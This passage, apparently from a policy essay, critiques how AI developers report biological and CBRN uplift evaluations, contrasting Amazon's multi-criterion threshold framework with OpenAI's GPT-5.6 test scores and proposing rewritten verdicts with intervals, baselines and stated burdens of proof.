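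Even their summary of past verdicts pairs some verdicts with the wrong evidence. It bases the verdict of "no significant uplift" for GPT-4o on RAND's experiment, which used chatbots from summer 2023, before GPT-4o existed. It also lists the 1.82× result for Opus 4 beside the verdict on the lower threshold, although the relevant trial for that threshold gave 2.53×, the figure Gupta and colleagues list for the same model. Casual readers will make such mistakes too, since specialists who set out to compare verdicts made them.

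### Replacing one adjective with several criteria

Each uplift study defines a novice, an attack and a worrying result in its own way. In Amazon's threshold exceedance framework, Gupta and colleagues fix all three definitions before collecting data. For biology, a novice must have passed at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field, and the attack must aim to cause at least 100 casualties. Specialists then grade the plans without knowing which ones involved the model, and the results are judged against four criteria.

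In the full study, 527 participants wrote plans across the four CBRN domains. Some used the model from the start. Others wrote a plan with a search engine, and about half of these returned on a second day to improve it with the model. The results for biology were mixed:

| Criterion | Level set for concern | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over public tools | Statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, in both new and revised plans | Not met |
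| Instruction at expert level | 10% of ratings | 19%, met |
| Interactive technical instruction | 70% of plans | 96%, met |
| Reliability: average estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 26% | 7%, not met |
| Reliability: average estimated chance of mass casualties | 4% | 2.6%, not met |

A developer could publish these results in place of "no meaningful uplift". Readers would learn that the model often taught at an expert level but didn't measurably improve people's plans by the required amount. When the next model was released, they could also see which finding had changed. The framework would replace the unstructured judgment developers now use to combine unrelated tests, but only for attacks that people plan on paper.

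It would not remove judgment from the criteria. On a probability scale, the threshold of 10% of the range is ten percentage points. A model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 8% would not count as giving material uplift on that measure, even though the estimate would be eight times as high. The rule also requires two comparisons to both be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, so a model is treated as safe by default.

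The reliability result also depends on which experts' estimate is used. Technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, while specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is defensible because an attack fails if either the science or the operation fails. Averaging the two would have given about 11%, well above the level for concern.

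Other companies couldn't adopt the final rule without changing their thresholds. Under that rule, a model counts as providing uplift only if it meets every criterion, including reliability. According to Gupta and colleagues' own comparison, only Amazon's framework requires reliability for these weapons, so a model could fall below Amazon's threshold and still be High by OpenAI's definition. The frameworks also use different baselines. Meta's 2026 framework counts existing AI among the tools a model must improve on, while Google DeepMind's excludes generative AI.

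### One verdict rewritten

OpenAI based its precautionary verdict about GPT-5.6 on three of four test scores exceeding their thresholds. This verdict is a good candidate for rewriting because the company published the scores, though without intervals. The rough 95% intervals below treat each test's questions as a random sample.

| Test | Questions | Best score | Approximate interval | Threshold |
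|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 55.5% | 50–61% | 31% |
| Written protocol errors | 108 | 43.5% | 34–53% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, refusals counted as correct | 60 | 84.1% | 75–93% | 80% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.0% | 40–56% | 36.4% |

The virology result is clearly above its threshold, but the tacit knowledge result is not clearly above its own, because its interval includes 80%. The result for unpublished protocols is less certain than it looks. Its 156 questions come in groups of three about the same protocol, so the true interval is probably wider. "Three out of four" is an accurate count of the scores, but it gives a marginal result the same weight as a decisive one.

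A clearer verdict would separate what OpenAI measured from what it presumed and what it did:

| Part | Rewritten verdict |
|---|---|
| Effect size | OpenAI reports no measurement of how much GPT-5.6 raises a novice's chance of creating a known biological threat. On virology troubleshooting, the best model scored 55.5% and experts averaged 22.1%. |
| Interval | None for uplift. For the virology score, about 50% to 61%. |
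| Baseline | The High threshold compares the model's help with the tools of 2021. The four tests compare the model with human experts instead. |
| Burden | OpenAI presumes that all three models are High. It will reconsider if a laboratory trial rules out an improvement larger than a stated limit. |
| Action | OpenAI is releasing all three with High safeguards, adapted to each model. |

The first row is the most informative because it shows that the central quantity is missing, which a reader of the original could easily overlook. OpenAI would still have to choose the limit in the fourth row. For Opus 4, Anthropic could have filled in the first two rows with an uplift of 2.53× and an interval of very roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

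Such wording can give a false impression of precision, because an interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from which questions were on the test, not whether the test tracks real danger. OpenAI explained in the deep research card that it had calculated its intervals by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of questions, which can underestimate even the first kind of uncertainty when there are few questions. A developer would have to print that warning beside the number, and many readers would remember only the number.

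This rewrite uses only published scores, so it has less risk of revealing hazardous detail. The risk would be greater if a developer had measured uplift stage by stage, because the results could show an attacker where the model helps most. The developer could then publish the combined figure and give the breakdown to outside evaluators in confidence.

Legal exposure may be what deters companies from being more explicit. After an attack, a plaintiff could quote "reports no measurement" and ask why the company released the model anyway. California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. A stated limit would also let outsiders point to the exact trial result that should have changed the company's mind, although that is largely the purpose of stating one. OpenAI has already disclosed the action and the present presumption, and neither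 needs new measurements, so it could state them separately in its next card at almost no extra risk.
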